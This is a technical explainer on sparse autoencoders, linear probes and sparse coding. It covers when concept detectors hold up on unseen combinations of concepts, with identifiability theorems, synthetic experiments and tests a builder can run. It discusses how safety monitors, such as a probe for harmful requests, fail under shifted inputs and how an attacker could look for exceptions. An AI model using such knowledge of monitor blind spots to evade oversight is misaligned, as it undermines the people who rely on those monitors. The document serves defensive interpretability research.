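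That example is unusually convenient. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) proves that an SAE's simple encoder cannot, in general, perform accurate sparse inference, even when the problem is solvable.

The encoder's advantage is speed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say FISTA takes 100 to 300 iterations per activation, which is a lot for a monitor that runs on every token. LISTA is a compromise that turns the iterations of such a method into trainable layers and needs 10 to 20 of them. Sun et al. (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose grouping related features to balance the computation needed to solve each case against the limits of a single pass.

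### What a new pair does to a probe and an SAE

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested these methods on artificial activations, where they knew the true concepts. Their smallest case is the three-concept example described earlier, with two-dimensional activations and only the pair of concepts 1 and 3 missing from training. The label is positive when the strength of concept 1 is above 0.5.

They derived how well a linear probe does on the new pair if it makes no mistakes on the familiar ones. To be right whenever concepts 1 and 2 occur together, the probe must ignore concept 2, and in two dimensions this fixes its response to concept 3. If the three directions are 120° apart and concept 1's is twice as long as the others, the probe reports a positive only when

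z1 > 0.5 + z3/2

It therefore misses half the positives, makes no other errors, and gets 75% of the new inputs right. At other angles, the formula gives accuracies from just over 50% to nearly 100%.

The SAE failed differently. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave its encoder an extra layer of 256 units, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly on familiar pairs but represented every activation from the new pair as one of the familiar pairs. Sparse coding recovered all three pairs. The bigger encoder had apparently learned which concepts go together, so a more powerful encoder is not enough if it is never trained on the missing combination.

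### The larger synthetic test

The larger experiments use 50 to 10,000 concepts, usually with ten active at once. Each active concept gets a random strength between 0 and 1, and a random matrix turns the strengths into an activation with fewer dimensions than concepts (for example, 47 dimensions for 100 concepts). The label again depends on whether concept 1 is stronger than 0.5.

With 100 concepts, the rule for withholding combinations works like this:

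- In training, concept 1 occurs only with concepts 2 to 50. Inputs without concept 1 can contain any of the others.
- In the test, every input contains concept 1, and its companions all come from concepts 51 to 100.

Every concept occurs in training, so this is a purely compositional shift. In training, whenever any concept from 51 to 100 is present, concept 1 is absent and the label is negative. A classifier that learns this pattern will miss positives in the test, where every companion concept comes from that range.

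The methods differ in where the dictionary comes from and how they find the active features:

| Method | Dictionary | Active features found by |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, true dictionary | the true directions | FISTA |
| Sparse coding, learned dictionary | alternating optimisation | FISTA |
| SAE | trained together with the encoder | one pass |
| SAE with the encoder swapped out | the SAE's | FISTA, starting from zero |
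| SAE with refinement | the SAE's | FISTA, starting from the encoder's output |
| Linear probe | none | – |

Alternating optimisation holds the dictionary fixed and solves for the strengths, then holds the strengths fixed and adjusts the dictionary's directions to reduce the reconstruction error. It repeats these two steps.

To measure accuracy, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained the same kind of logistic classifier on each method's output, or on the raw activation for the linear probe. They also computed an AUROC from the single feature that best matched the label on familiar data. Their third measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), covers all the concepts at once. To compute it, they paired each feature with one true concept, choosing the pairs that fit best, and averaged the correlations. An MCC of 1 means the method has recovered every concept, up to order and scale.

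### What happened on the withheld combinations

With the true dictionary, sparse coding had an accuracy of about 0.97 on withheld combinations regardless of the number of concepts, so the activations contained enough information to classify them. With a learned dictionary, its accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe, for up to 500 concepts, but it did worse than the probe when there were more. Classifiers trained on SAE features had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any number of concepts.

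More training data did not fix the SAEs' failure. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the training set from 100 examples to 100,000, with 100 concepts, the MCC of the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, while that of the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar weakness without any shift. Linear probes trained on two million artificial activations detected the true features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

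Learned sparse coding is a different matter. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe its decline at larger sizes as a problem of scale, but they kept the training set at 5,000 examples as the number of concepts grew. With ten concepts active per example, the average number of examples per concept is easy to calculate:

| Concepts | Training examples | Examples per concept | MCC with a learned dictionary |
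|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | about 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | about 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 | about 0.3 |

At 500 concepts, the largest size at which the method clearly beat the probe, each concept had about 100 examples. No method could be expected to learn 10,000 directions from five examples of each. The experiment on training-set size used only 100 concepts, so it is still unclear whether dictionary learning fails when there are many concepts or just needs more data.

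At 10,000 concepts, the linear probe's AUROC on withheld combinations was about 0.93, but its MCC was 0.07. For both measures, the probe is a regression trained on the true strengths of all the concepts. It ranked inputs well by concept 1 but recovered almost nothing about the typical concept. The shortage of examples is probably part of the reason here too, because concept 1 must have been far more common than the rest for the probe to learn it so well. The 0.93 is still useful to someone who needs a detector for concept 1 alone, but it doesn't show that the other concepts can be read in the same way.

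### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues have published two explanations of why the SAEs fail. In the abstract in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, they blame the one-pass encoder. They write that the amortisation gap dominates all other sources of error, and that solving for each input substantially improves results on new combinations even with an SAE's own dictionary. In the preprint, they blame the dictionary and report that replacing the encoder does not close the gap.

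Both explanations could be partly true, since a change can help without closing a gap. But the encoder and the dictionary cannot each be the main problem in the same SAE. The measurements in the preprint can help to decide, because several of them separate the two kinds of error:

| Measurement | What it compares | What a low value points to |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | learned directions and true directions | the dictionary |
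| Precision | active features and the concepts really present | the encoder, if the directions are good |
| MCC | feature strengths and true strengths | either or both |

For the ReLU and JumpReLU versions, the dictionary is clearly bad. Its directions matched the true ones poorly, though their lengths were about right and correcting them made no difference. Swapping in FISTA with the default penalty λ barely changed the MCC. That penalty may have limited the improvement, because with a better one the swap raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 at 5,000 concepts. This was still far below the MCC of about 0.95 that sparse coding reached with the true dictionary.

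TopK gives the opposite result. With 100 concepts, the average cosine between its directions and the true ones was 0.93, and about 90% of the directions were close to correct. Yet only 49% of the features its encoder switched on matched a concept that was present. With that encoder, the MCC levelled off at 0.45 or below even on familiar data, while FISTA with the same dictionary reached about 0.87 on the withheld combinations. The encoder was therefore the main problem here, as stated in the proceedings abstract. TopK is mentioned as an exception in the preprint, but it also has the best dictionary of the SAEs, so the choice of encoder matters most for it.

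The comparison becomes uninformative at 5,000 concepts. The preprint's main text reports cosines of only 0.2 to 0.35 for both SAEs and learned sparse coding, but an appendix caption puts TopK above 0.9 at every size. If the main text is right, every learned dictionary is poor at 5,000 concepts, perhaps because each concept has only about ten examples.

The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may also have been poor examples of their kind. At small sizes they activated about 90% of their features on each input, which is far from sparse. They were trained with a sparsity penalty of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 in FISTA. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the FISTA penalty to check whether this mismatch explained their results, but that cannot fix a dictionary the SAE learned under a weak penalty. A better-tuned SAE might have learned better directions.

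The measurements support neither explanation as a general rule. A better way of using a bad dictionary improves an SAE little, though the encoder can lose much of the value of a good one. Even a poor dictionary had some use as a starting point. With 100 concepts, alternating optimisation reached an MCC of 0.94 in five rounds when it began from TopK's dictionary, compared with about 50 rounds from a random start.

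In a real network, the true directions and concepts are unknown, so nobody can compute the cosines or the precision. A builder can still replace the encoder with FISTA, keeping the SAE's dictionary, then train the same classifier on each one's output and compare the two on withheld combinations. If FISTA does much better, the encoder caused the failure. If both do badly while a probe on the raw activations does well, the dictionary has probably lost the concept or scattered it across features. Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) provide code for this and the other comparisons in *Compositional Sparse OOD*.

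### SAE probes on real language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, but only in distribution. The Pythia test used eight text-classification datasets, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. None of these tests withheld a combination, so their evidence about new combinations comes entirely from synthetic experiments.

Kantamneni and colleagues come closer to the question. They trained probes on 113 datasets, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. For an SAE probe, they passed the last token's activation through a published SAE, kept the features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those. With plenty of balanced data, they compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on each dataset and picked the one with the best validation AUROC. They picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113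 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score.

They then tested eight of the tasks on shifted data, with 300 examples each. Two used deliberately difficult versions of grammar and inference tasks, three changed the language, and three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally outperformed the SAE probes. These shifts introduce new languages, names and styles, so they are not purely compositional.

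Their analysis of one failure is more informative than the averages. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the shifted version translated the sentences into French. One SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. It was most active on the English phrase and did not respond to the French one. So the feature represented the meaning "living room" only when it was expressed in English. The builder's list may treat "living room" and "French" as separate concepts, but this SAE has no single feature for "living room" across both languages.

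Misleading features explained less of the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues used a language model to rank each probe's eight features by relevance, then removed the ones it rated as spurious. This raised the AUROC under the shift by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three datasets, much less than the drop they were trying to explain. A probe can therefore still fail under the shift even if its builder inspects the features and finds them all relevant.

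Reading the features can still help with listing confounders. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a feature that responds mainly to punctuation separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI-written texts ended more often in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space. They made the same discovery with ordinary logistic regression by looking at which tokens it scored highest in other text.

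Some earlier successes of SAE probes came from comparisons with weak baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's highest value over all tokens, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when both used the last token. Once they added a baseline that also used all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accepts that the choice of baseline mattered here but warns against explaining every disagreement this way. Studies of SAE probes also differ in their activations, selected features and classifiers.

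Better training may narrow the gap. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tried to break up correlations in the SAE's training text by replacing 30% of the tokens with "...". On Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted datasets, this raised the average AUROC by 1.48 percentage points for Pythia-160M and 2.4 points for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on the raw activations still scored higher for both models. The improvement supports the idea that SAEs learn combinations from their training text, though random masking is a crude way to separate concepts.

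The strongest recent case for SAEs concerns steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) answers a 2025 comparison in which SAEs did much worse than simple methods. With a new way of labelling features, SAEs performed about as well as that comparison's LoRA baseline, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. So some of the poor results came from wrong labels rather than from the features themselves. Better labels could help probes whose builders select features by their descriptions, but they would not have helped Kantamneni and colleagues' main probes, which used features selected by their activity. A feature can also be good for steering without being a reliable detector, because having the right effect when someone turns it up doesn't guarantee that it switches on whenever the concept is present.

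### Who lives in Paris?

So far a combination has meant a set of concepts, but two texts with the same concepts can pair them differently. For example, "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London" contains the same concepts as "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris". If an activation were only the sum of one direction per concept, and each concept had the same strength in both texts, the two texts would have the same activation. A network that answers questions about them correctly must also represent which person lives in which city, a relation known as binding.

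*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* examines how a two-layer transformer looks up facts in an artificial task, which it solves perfectly. For each fact, the first layer writes the answer along with an "address" that is roughly the sum of a part for the person and a part for the relation. The second layer finds the matching address and retrieves the answer. Linear probes read the address with 100% accuracy, and altering it made the network give the answer to a different question, which shows that the network uses the address.

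An SAE trained on the same activations did not give the addresses clean features of their own. The network still solved every case when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, so the information had survived, but not in a form that someone could use by reading one feature at a time. An ordinary linear probe works here and SAE features do not, and good reconstruction does not reveal the problem. The network is very small and has a single artificial task, so the result may not carry over to language models.

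A different toy network stores the order of two inputs in the relative strengths of features, without a separate feature for it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports that SAEs trained on this network learned features whose values varied with that order. Recording only whether each feature is on or off would lose this information, so doing so is risky when the target is a relation.

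*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) anticipated both difficulties. It describes how some ways of combining concepts could hide a relation from a search for meaningful directions, while others could produce several "echo" features for one concept. An echo could explain why a detector works when a person makes a threat but not when they receive one. To check for this, a withheld-combination test needs examples with the same concepts in swapped roles.

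## Which identifiability assumptions to test, and how

An SAE can reconstruct its training activations almost perfectly and still learn the wrong features, because many dictionaries fit the same activations. Concepts are identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one solution, up to relabelling and rescaling. To trust a probe on untested combinations of concepts, a builder needs to know which assumptions rule out the wrong solutions and whether those assumptions hold in the network.

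### Many dictionaries fit the same activations

The equation y = Az does not make the concepts identifiable. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, any invertible square matrix M gives

y = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

The dictionary AM with the strengths M⁻¹z therefore produces exactly the same activations as the true dictionary A with the true strengths z.

In the invented network, "false" has the direction (1, 0) and "French" has the direction (0, 1). If M has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the alternative dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1).

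| Text | Activation | True strengths (false, French) | Alternative strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, not French | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| False, French | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| True, French | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The alternative's first feature detects false statements in other languages but is off for false statements in French. If the training data contain only these two kinds of text, a method that favors few active features will choose the alternative, because it describes each text with a single feature. Adding a true statement in French favors the correct dictionary, which needs one feature for that text while the alternative needs two. Favoring sparsity therefore finds the correct dictionary only if the data contain enough different combinations of features.

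The problem remains even with labels. In the earlier two-concept example, z1 and z2 fit the training labels equally well, so the labels did not identify which of them was the target.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish whether an activation determines the strengths when the dictionary is known from whether the activations determine the dictionary itself. Sparse coding with the true directions requires only that the strengths be determined, while an SAE requires both.

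Four assumptions appear in the theorems that could justify trusting a probe on new combinations of concepts: the concepts add up, few of them are active at once, the data include enough different combinations of them, and the network represents each concept the same way in new contexts.

### Do the concepts add up?

In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues asked what activations must look like if linear probes are to work on every combination of k concepts, each either present or absent. They set three requirements:

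- Divisibility: for every combination, some point in activation space receives exactly those labels from the probes.
- Transferability: probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all 2^k combinations correctly.
- Stability: probes trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities.

Training the probes by gradient descent on the logistic loss leads to the maximum-margin probe. The theorem covers two rules for which concept combinations the training set contains. One permits any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The other permits an anchor combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept.

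Under either rule, the requirements force the activation to be a sum of one contribution per concept. The vector that a concept adds when it goes from absent to present must also be perpendicular to the vector for every other concept. The proof is easiest to follow for anchor designs:

1. Only one training combination differs from the anchor in concept i. It is alone on its side of the boundary of the probe for concept i, so it lies exactly on the margin.
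2. Every combination plays this part in some permitted design, and stability makes the probe the same in all of them. Every combination therefore lies exactly on the margin, and changing any other concept leaves the score for concept i as it was.
3. The weights of a maximum-margin probe point along the shortest line between the two classes. The scores from step 2 force this line to join two combinations that differ only in concept i. Adding concept i therefore moves the activation by the same vector whatever else is present.
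4. This vector is parallel to the weights of the probe for concept i. Adding concept i doesn't change the scores of the other probes, so the vector is perpendicular to their weights, and therefore to the other concepts' vectors.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for the same setting. If the concepts combine additively and their vectors are perpendicular, the probes transfer to every combination.

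The invented network shows why overlapping directions cause problems. The direction for "false" is (1, 0), the direction for "medical" is (0.8, 0.6), and the threshold is 0.5 in both rows.

| Training combinations | Weights of the probe for "false" | New combination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither, false only, medical only | (1, −4/3) | false and medical | 1, right |
| neither, false only, false and medical | (1, 0) | medical only | 0.8, wrong |

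The concepts add up exactly, and the theorem permits both training sets. But the directions overlap, so the outcome depends on which combination is missing. If "medical" were at (0, 1) instead, both training sets would produce the same probe, which would be right on all four combinations.

Even when concepts add up in perpendicular directions, a probe can still fail if the training set has too few combinations. The concepts in the earlier two-concept example met both conditions, yet the probe was wrong on both new combinations. Its training set had only two combinations, and the theorem requires three.

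### Measuring additivity

A builder can test additivity by averaging. The test needs equal numbers of examples of every combination. After subtracting the overall mean from the activations, the builder averages all those with "harmful" to estimate that value's contribution, and does the same for "harmless", "hostile", "polite" and so on. Adding the right contributions gives a prediction for each activation, and

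R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

is the share of the variance that the predictions explain. If the concepts add up perfectly, R² is 1. On the company's original data this test would be useless, because every harmful request is also hostile and the average for "harmful" would include the contribution of hostility. The company needs its written examples for this.

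Uselis and colleagues apply two corrections before computing R². They keep only the directions that the probes use, so that information about other things in the picture doesn't count as error. They then whiten the activations so that a few high-variance directions can't dominate the result.

Image models in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The ranges overlap slightly because they cover several datasets, but every model beat the baseline. The average cosine between the vectors of different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in an untrained one. So these networks have part of the structure that the theorem requires.

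Models with a higher R² also did better on unseen combinations, whether the probes' training data covered a tiny fraction of the combinations or nearly all of them. R² is therefore useful for choosing between models, but a high R² doesn't guarantee that a particular probe will work, and nobody has established an R² above which probes are safe. The evidence comes from image models and may not carry over to language models.

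A concept can be easy to decode even if its effect on the activation doesn't simply add to the effects of other concepts. Suppose the activation is (0, 0) with neither of two concepts, (1, 0) with concept 1, (0, 1) with concept 2, and (0.4, 3) with both. A probe with weights (1, 0.2) and a threshold of 0.6 detects concept 1 correctly in all four cases. But if training leaves out the case with both concepts, the maximum-margin probe uses only the first coordinate, with a threshold of 0.5, and misses concept 1 there. Without the two corrections, R² is 0.84 in this example, so even a fairly high value doesn't rule out this failure.

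*Beyond Decodability* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports that image models trained from scratch often end up in this state. In a longer paper from the same year, Uselis and colleagues varied the share of all possible combinations that the network saw in training:

| Combinations seen in training | Probes trained on all combinations | The network on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | below 80% accurate | about chance |
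| 25% to 75% | 100% accurate | 60% to 80% accurate |
| over 75% | 100% accurate | over 90% accurate on most datasets |

The concepts added up well, with an R² above 0.8, only when the data included over 75% of the combinations. Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not have this effect. In a separate test with four times as much data, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% on unseen combinations.

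The middle row is the dangerous one for a probe builder. If a probe trained on every combination works, the layer gives linear access to the concept, but a probe trained on only some of the combinations may still fail on the rest.

### Are few concepts active, and do their sums stay distinct?

Sparse coding can tolerate overlapping directions, but it assumes that no input has more than k active concepts and that different sparse combinations give different activations. The usual condition for this is the restricted isometry property. A dictionary D has this property at order s if, for some δ below 1,

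(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every list of strengths h with at most s non-zero entries. D then roughly preserves the length of every such list.

For inputs with up to k active concepts, the property has to hold at order 2k. Suppose two different lists h and h′, each with at most k non-zero entries, gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and D would map it to zero. The lower bound rules this out, so each activation has only one description using at most k concepts.

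The invented network fails the test for k = 2. Its direction for "medical" is (0.8, 0.6), which equals 0.8 times "false" plus 0.6 times "French". A text that is "medical" with strength 1 therefore has the same activation as a text that is "false" with strength 0.8 and "French" with strength 0.6. Sparse coding always returns "medical" for this activation, because a total strength of 1 is less than 1.4, so it is wrong whenever the text is actually "false" and "French". If each text had only one active concept, this ambiguity would not arise, because no two of the three directions are parallel.

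Checking restricted isometry for a large dictionary would mean examining an astronomical number of sets of directions. A quick check exists, but it is very strict. If all directions have length 1 and no two have a cosine above μ in absolute value, then

‖Dh‖² ≥ (1 − (s − 1)μ)‖h‖²

so descriptions with k active features are unique whenever (2k − 1)μ is below 1. For ten active features, μ has to be below 0.053. But among 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.10, and random directions usually preserve sparse lists well. Failing this check therefore proves little.

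A more informative test is to plant known combinations of features. The builder picks a few features from the learned dictionary, including some that never occur together in the training data, and gives them random strengths. The builder then adds up their directions with realistic noise and checks whether the method recovers the features. Repeating this with more features shows how many can be combined before recovery starts to fail. The builder can then compare that number with the number of features active on real inputs.

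Another useful test is to compare how many features the dictionary needs to rebuild familiar and new combinations equally well. If it needs many more for new combinations, that suggests the dictionary contains combinations instead of concepts, as with the true French text in the first table.

Both tests examine the learned dictionary, whose directions may be wrong, as the ReLU SAE's were in the synthetic experiments. The tests do not show how many concepts are active in the network itself.

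### More concepts than dimensions

According to Uselis and colleagues' 2026 paper, linear probes can classify every combination of k concepts correctly only if the activation has at least k dimensions. This seems to contradict superposition, because a layer in superposition holds more concepts than it has dimensions, and linear probes can sometimes read all of them.

The two claims cover different sets of combinations. In a plane, the probes for three concepts each have a straight line as their boundary. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts have eight combinations, so at least one combination has no region. The same is true for any k concepts in fewer than k dimensions.

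Now put the three concepts at 120° to one another, with directions of length 1. A probe that uses concept 1's own direction gives these scores:

| Combination | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|
| concept 1 alone | 1 |
| concept 1 with one other | 0.5 |
| none | 0 |
| one concept other than 1 | −0.5 |
| both others | −1 |
| all three | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the probe is right on all seven combinations of up to two concepts. It is wrong only when all three are present, because their directions cancel. The rule of one dimension per concept covers this last combination, but the guarantees of sparse recovery do not.

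Which result matters depends on how many concepts are on the list. A builder who lists ten concepts in a layer of 4,096 dimensions can reasonably require the probes to work on all 1,024 combinations, and the ten directions to be perpendicular. A million concepts in the same layer can't all have perpendicular directions, so any guarantee for them has to rely on sparsity.

### Do the data combine the concepts in enough ways?

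Restricted isometry makes the strengths identifiable for a given dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a theorem about identifying the dictionary itself. The theorem assumes that a true dictionary of M concepts exists, that at most K concepts are active at once, and that the lower half of the restricted isometry bound holds at order 2K. It also assumes richness, meaning that every set of K concepts occurs in the data with strengths that vary freely.

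They compare the true dictionary with any other that satisfies the same kind of bound and rebuilds every activation exactly. They prove that:

- no such dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K features
- one with M features and at most K per input must be the true dictionary, up to order
- one with fewer than M features must use at least 2K of them on some input.

The case K = 2 shows why a dictionary of the same size must be the true one. If the strengths of "false" and "French" vary freely, the texts with both fill a plane, and a competing dictionary needs two features that span the same plane. The texts with "false" and "medical" fill another plane. In a network with enough dimensions, the two planes meet in a single line, so the feature they share must lie along that line, which is the direction of "false".

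Richness is a strong assumption because there are so many sets of concepts. It also means that every combination of K concepts appears in the dictionary's training data. The theorem is still relevant to compositional shift because the dictionary and the probe can be trained on different data. The varied unlabelled text used to train an SAE may include polite threats, even if the company's 2,000 labelled requests contain none.

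A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, is closer to practice. It covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every concept and rebuild activations only approximately. Richness gives way to a weaker condition on pairs: whenever one concept is present, the other must be absent at least some fixed share of the time. The theorem also limits how unevenly the strengths can be distributed. Let p_i be the share of inputs that contain concept i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all concepts except the m most common. A near-optimal dictionary of size m then recovers concept i whenever

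p_i ≥ C·T(m)

for some constant C. Common concepts come first, and a larger dictionary recovers more of them. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as 1/i², the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of m, although SAEs recovered far more in simulations. A rare concept, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, may be among the last to get a feature of its own.

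No dictionary method can separate two concepts that always occur together. The builder can look for such pairs by labelling a sample of the SAE's training text. If none of 300 harmful texts is polite, with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of the harmful texts in that source are polite. Little in that text would then have led the SAE to learn harm and hostility as separate features.

A milder case is a hierarchy, where every text about jazz is also about music. Write "music" as concept i and "jazz" as concept j. For any number λ,

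z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + λz_j) a_i + z_j (a_j − λa_i)

so the data don't fix the direction for "jazz". With λ at or above zero, both versions switch each feature on for the same texts. When concepts are nested like this, comparing when two features are active is therefore a fairer test than comparing their directions.

### Do larger dictionaries and other datasets give the same features?

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two models that turn a text into a single vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features and counted two features as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

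If SAEs recover the most common concepts first, features in a small SAE should also appear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues compared feature directions and found that about 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger sizes. When they compared activity instead, the figures were 60% for the Gemini model and 66% for the Llama model.

Features should also stay the same when the training data changes. Between 26% and 59% of features matched between SAEs trained on five different text collections. Of the principal components, which depend heavily on the data, at most 15% matched, with a median of 1%.

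As an SAE grows, broad features should eventually appear alongside narrow ones. In an SAE with 2,048 features, the feature for words starting with "a" responded to only 24% of the test words starting with "ab", because a narrower feature responded to most of the others instead. With 131,072 features, the broad feature responded to 95% of the "ab" words. This absorption problem, described in the previous section, also went away when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per input as the largest, so the cause may have been too strict a limit on active features.

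These results support the theory's predictions but don't prove its assumptions. Vectors that summarise a whole text may also behave differently from the token-level activations that most probes use. Peng and colleagues suggest testing token-level activations next.

### Do different random seeds give the same features?

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) provides evidence against identifiable features. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

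In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which features reappear across runs. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

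The unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also active less than half as often, and 39% of their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

This fits the recovery principle, since rarer concepts should be harder to recover, but Gerasimov and colleagues offer another explanation. Although the individual unstable features changed from run to run, together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. The runs seem to have found different directions within a shared subspace, much as A and AM describe the same activations. In artificial data whose true features were confined to a few dimensions, SAEs also recovered the subspace but not the features.

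If unstable features are just rare, a larger SAE trained on more text should make them stable. If the data leave the directions within a subspace undetermined, a larger SAE won't help, but a probe that uses all the features in that subspace may still work. The first explanation could be true of some features and the second of others.

A builder can test the features that a probe relies on by training several more SAEs with new seeds and looking for matches. A feature with a 50% chance of reappearing in each run would reappear in all five of five runs only about 3% of the time. Passing this test doesn't prove that the feature is a true concept. If hostility and harm always occurred together in the training text, every run would probably learn the same merged feature. Retraining on text from another source, where the two don't always occur together, is a harder test.

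### Does a concept look the same in new contexts?

Concepts can be additive, sparse and well mixed in all the available data, and the network may still represent one of them differently in a new context. Mahajan and colleagues define compositional shift so that the distribution of inputs for a given combination is the same in training and in use. For an absent combination this is no help, because the training data offer nothing to compare it with. What connects it to the familiar combinations is an assumption about form. Applied to activations, it is

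p(y | z) = exp(−Σ E_i(y, z_i)) / N(z)

Each concept has its own term E_i, and N(z) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is why their method, compositional risk minimization, works on the combinations within reach of the training data:

1. If a learned model of this form fits a training combination, its sum of terms equals the true sum, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on y.
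2. A combination within reach is a weighted sum of training combinations, so its learned and true sums also differ only by a constant.
3. N(z) absorbs the constant, so the learned distribution is right for the new combination too.

Activations of the form y = Az plus Gaussian noise fit this assumption if the noise is the same for every combination. Expanding ‖y − Az‖² in the Gaussian formula gives one term involving y for each concept. The terms for overlaps between concept directions involve only z, so they go into N(z). The directions don't have to be perpendicular, but the method needs a separate constant for each combination. That may be why it lost so much accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA without those constants.

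In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) use a different restriction to handle new combinations. An additive decoder reconstructs an input as a sum of parts, each a possibly nonlinear function of its own group of hidden variables. They prove that, under certain conditions, exact reconstruction identifies the groups, and the decoder remains correct on every recombination of values seen in training. They tested this on images of two balls that move up and down, with no training image showing both balls in the upper half. On images with both balls in the upper half, the learned variables matched the true heights with a score of 89.5 out of 100 for an additive decoder and 73.7 for a non-additive one.

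This theorem doesn't cover SAEs, although an SAE also adds up one part per feature. The theorem requires each part to be sufficiently nonlinear, but an SAE's parts are linear, which is the case where AM fits as well as A. The training values must also form one connected region, because otherwise the learned variables can swap roles between regions. Concepts that are either present or absent don't form such a region. The theorem also assumes that each input is a sum of parts, which isn't true of a picture where one ball covers part of the other.

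A builder can test constancy directly by measuring a concept's vector in many contexts. For "French", the builder can translate English texts into French and average the change in activation separately for each context, such as medical texts or harmful requests. Noise alone will make these averages differ a little, and the builder can estimate how much by splitting the texts from one context in half and comparing the two averages. If the vectors agree in 30 randomly chosen contexts, then with 95% confidence they disagree in fewer than about 10% of similar contexts, though an attacker can still look for the exceptions.

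Another way to test the same assumption is to withhold each available combination from training in turn and measure the probe's accuracy on it, as the company did with its harmful French requests.

### What if there are no basic concepts to find?

All these theorems assume that the network has a definite set of concepts. Smith (2024) doubts this in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith accepts that many concepts have directions, but objects to safety arguments that depend on finding all of them.

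One of Smith's examples is a network that represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions. A dictionary with those six directions uses two features per picture. A wide SAE might learn nine features instead, one for each coloured shape, and use only one per picture.

Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out the nine-feature dictionary, because these data are not rich. No shape is both red and blue, and if every colour and shape always has the same strength, the strengths don't vary freely. Withholding a combination from training would reveal the difference between the dictionaries. If training contains no green squares, the six-direction dictionary can still describe one with its features for green and square. The other dictionary, which has one feature per coloured shape, will have learned only the other eight, none of which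 fits.

Smith also argues that a feature's meaning may depend on where the network uses it. In small language models, some features seemed to mark nouns as singular or plural in the circuit under study, but seemed to have a more specific meaning when judged by the texts that activated them most strongly. A builder who names a feature after its strongest examples may therefore misjudge what it does elsewhere.

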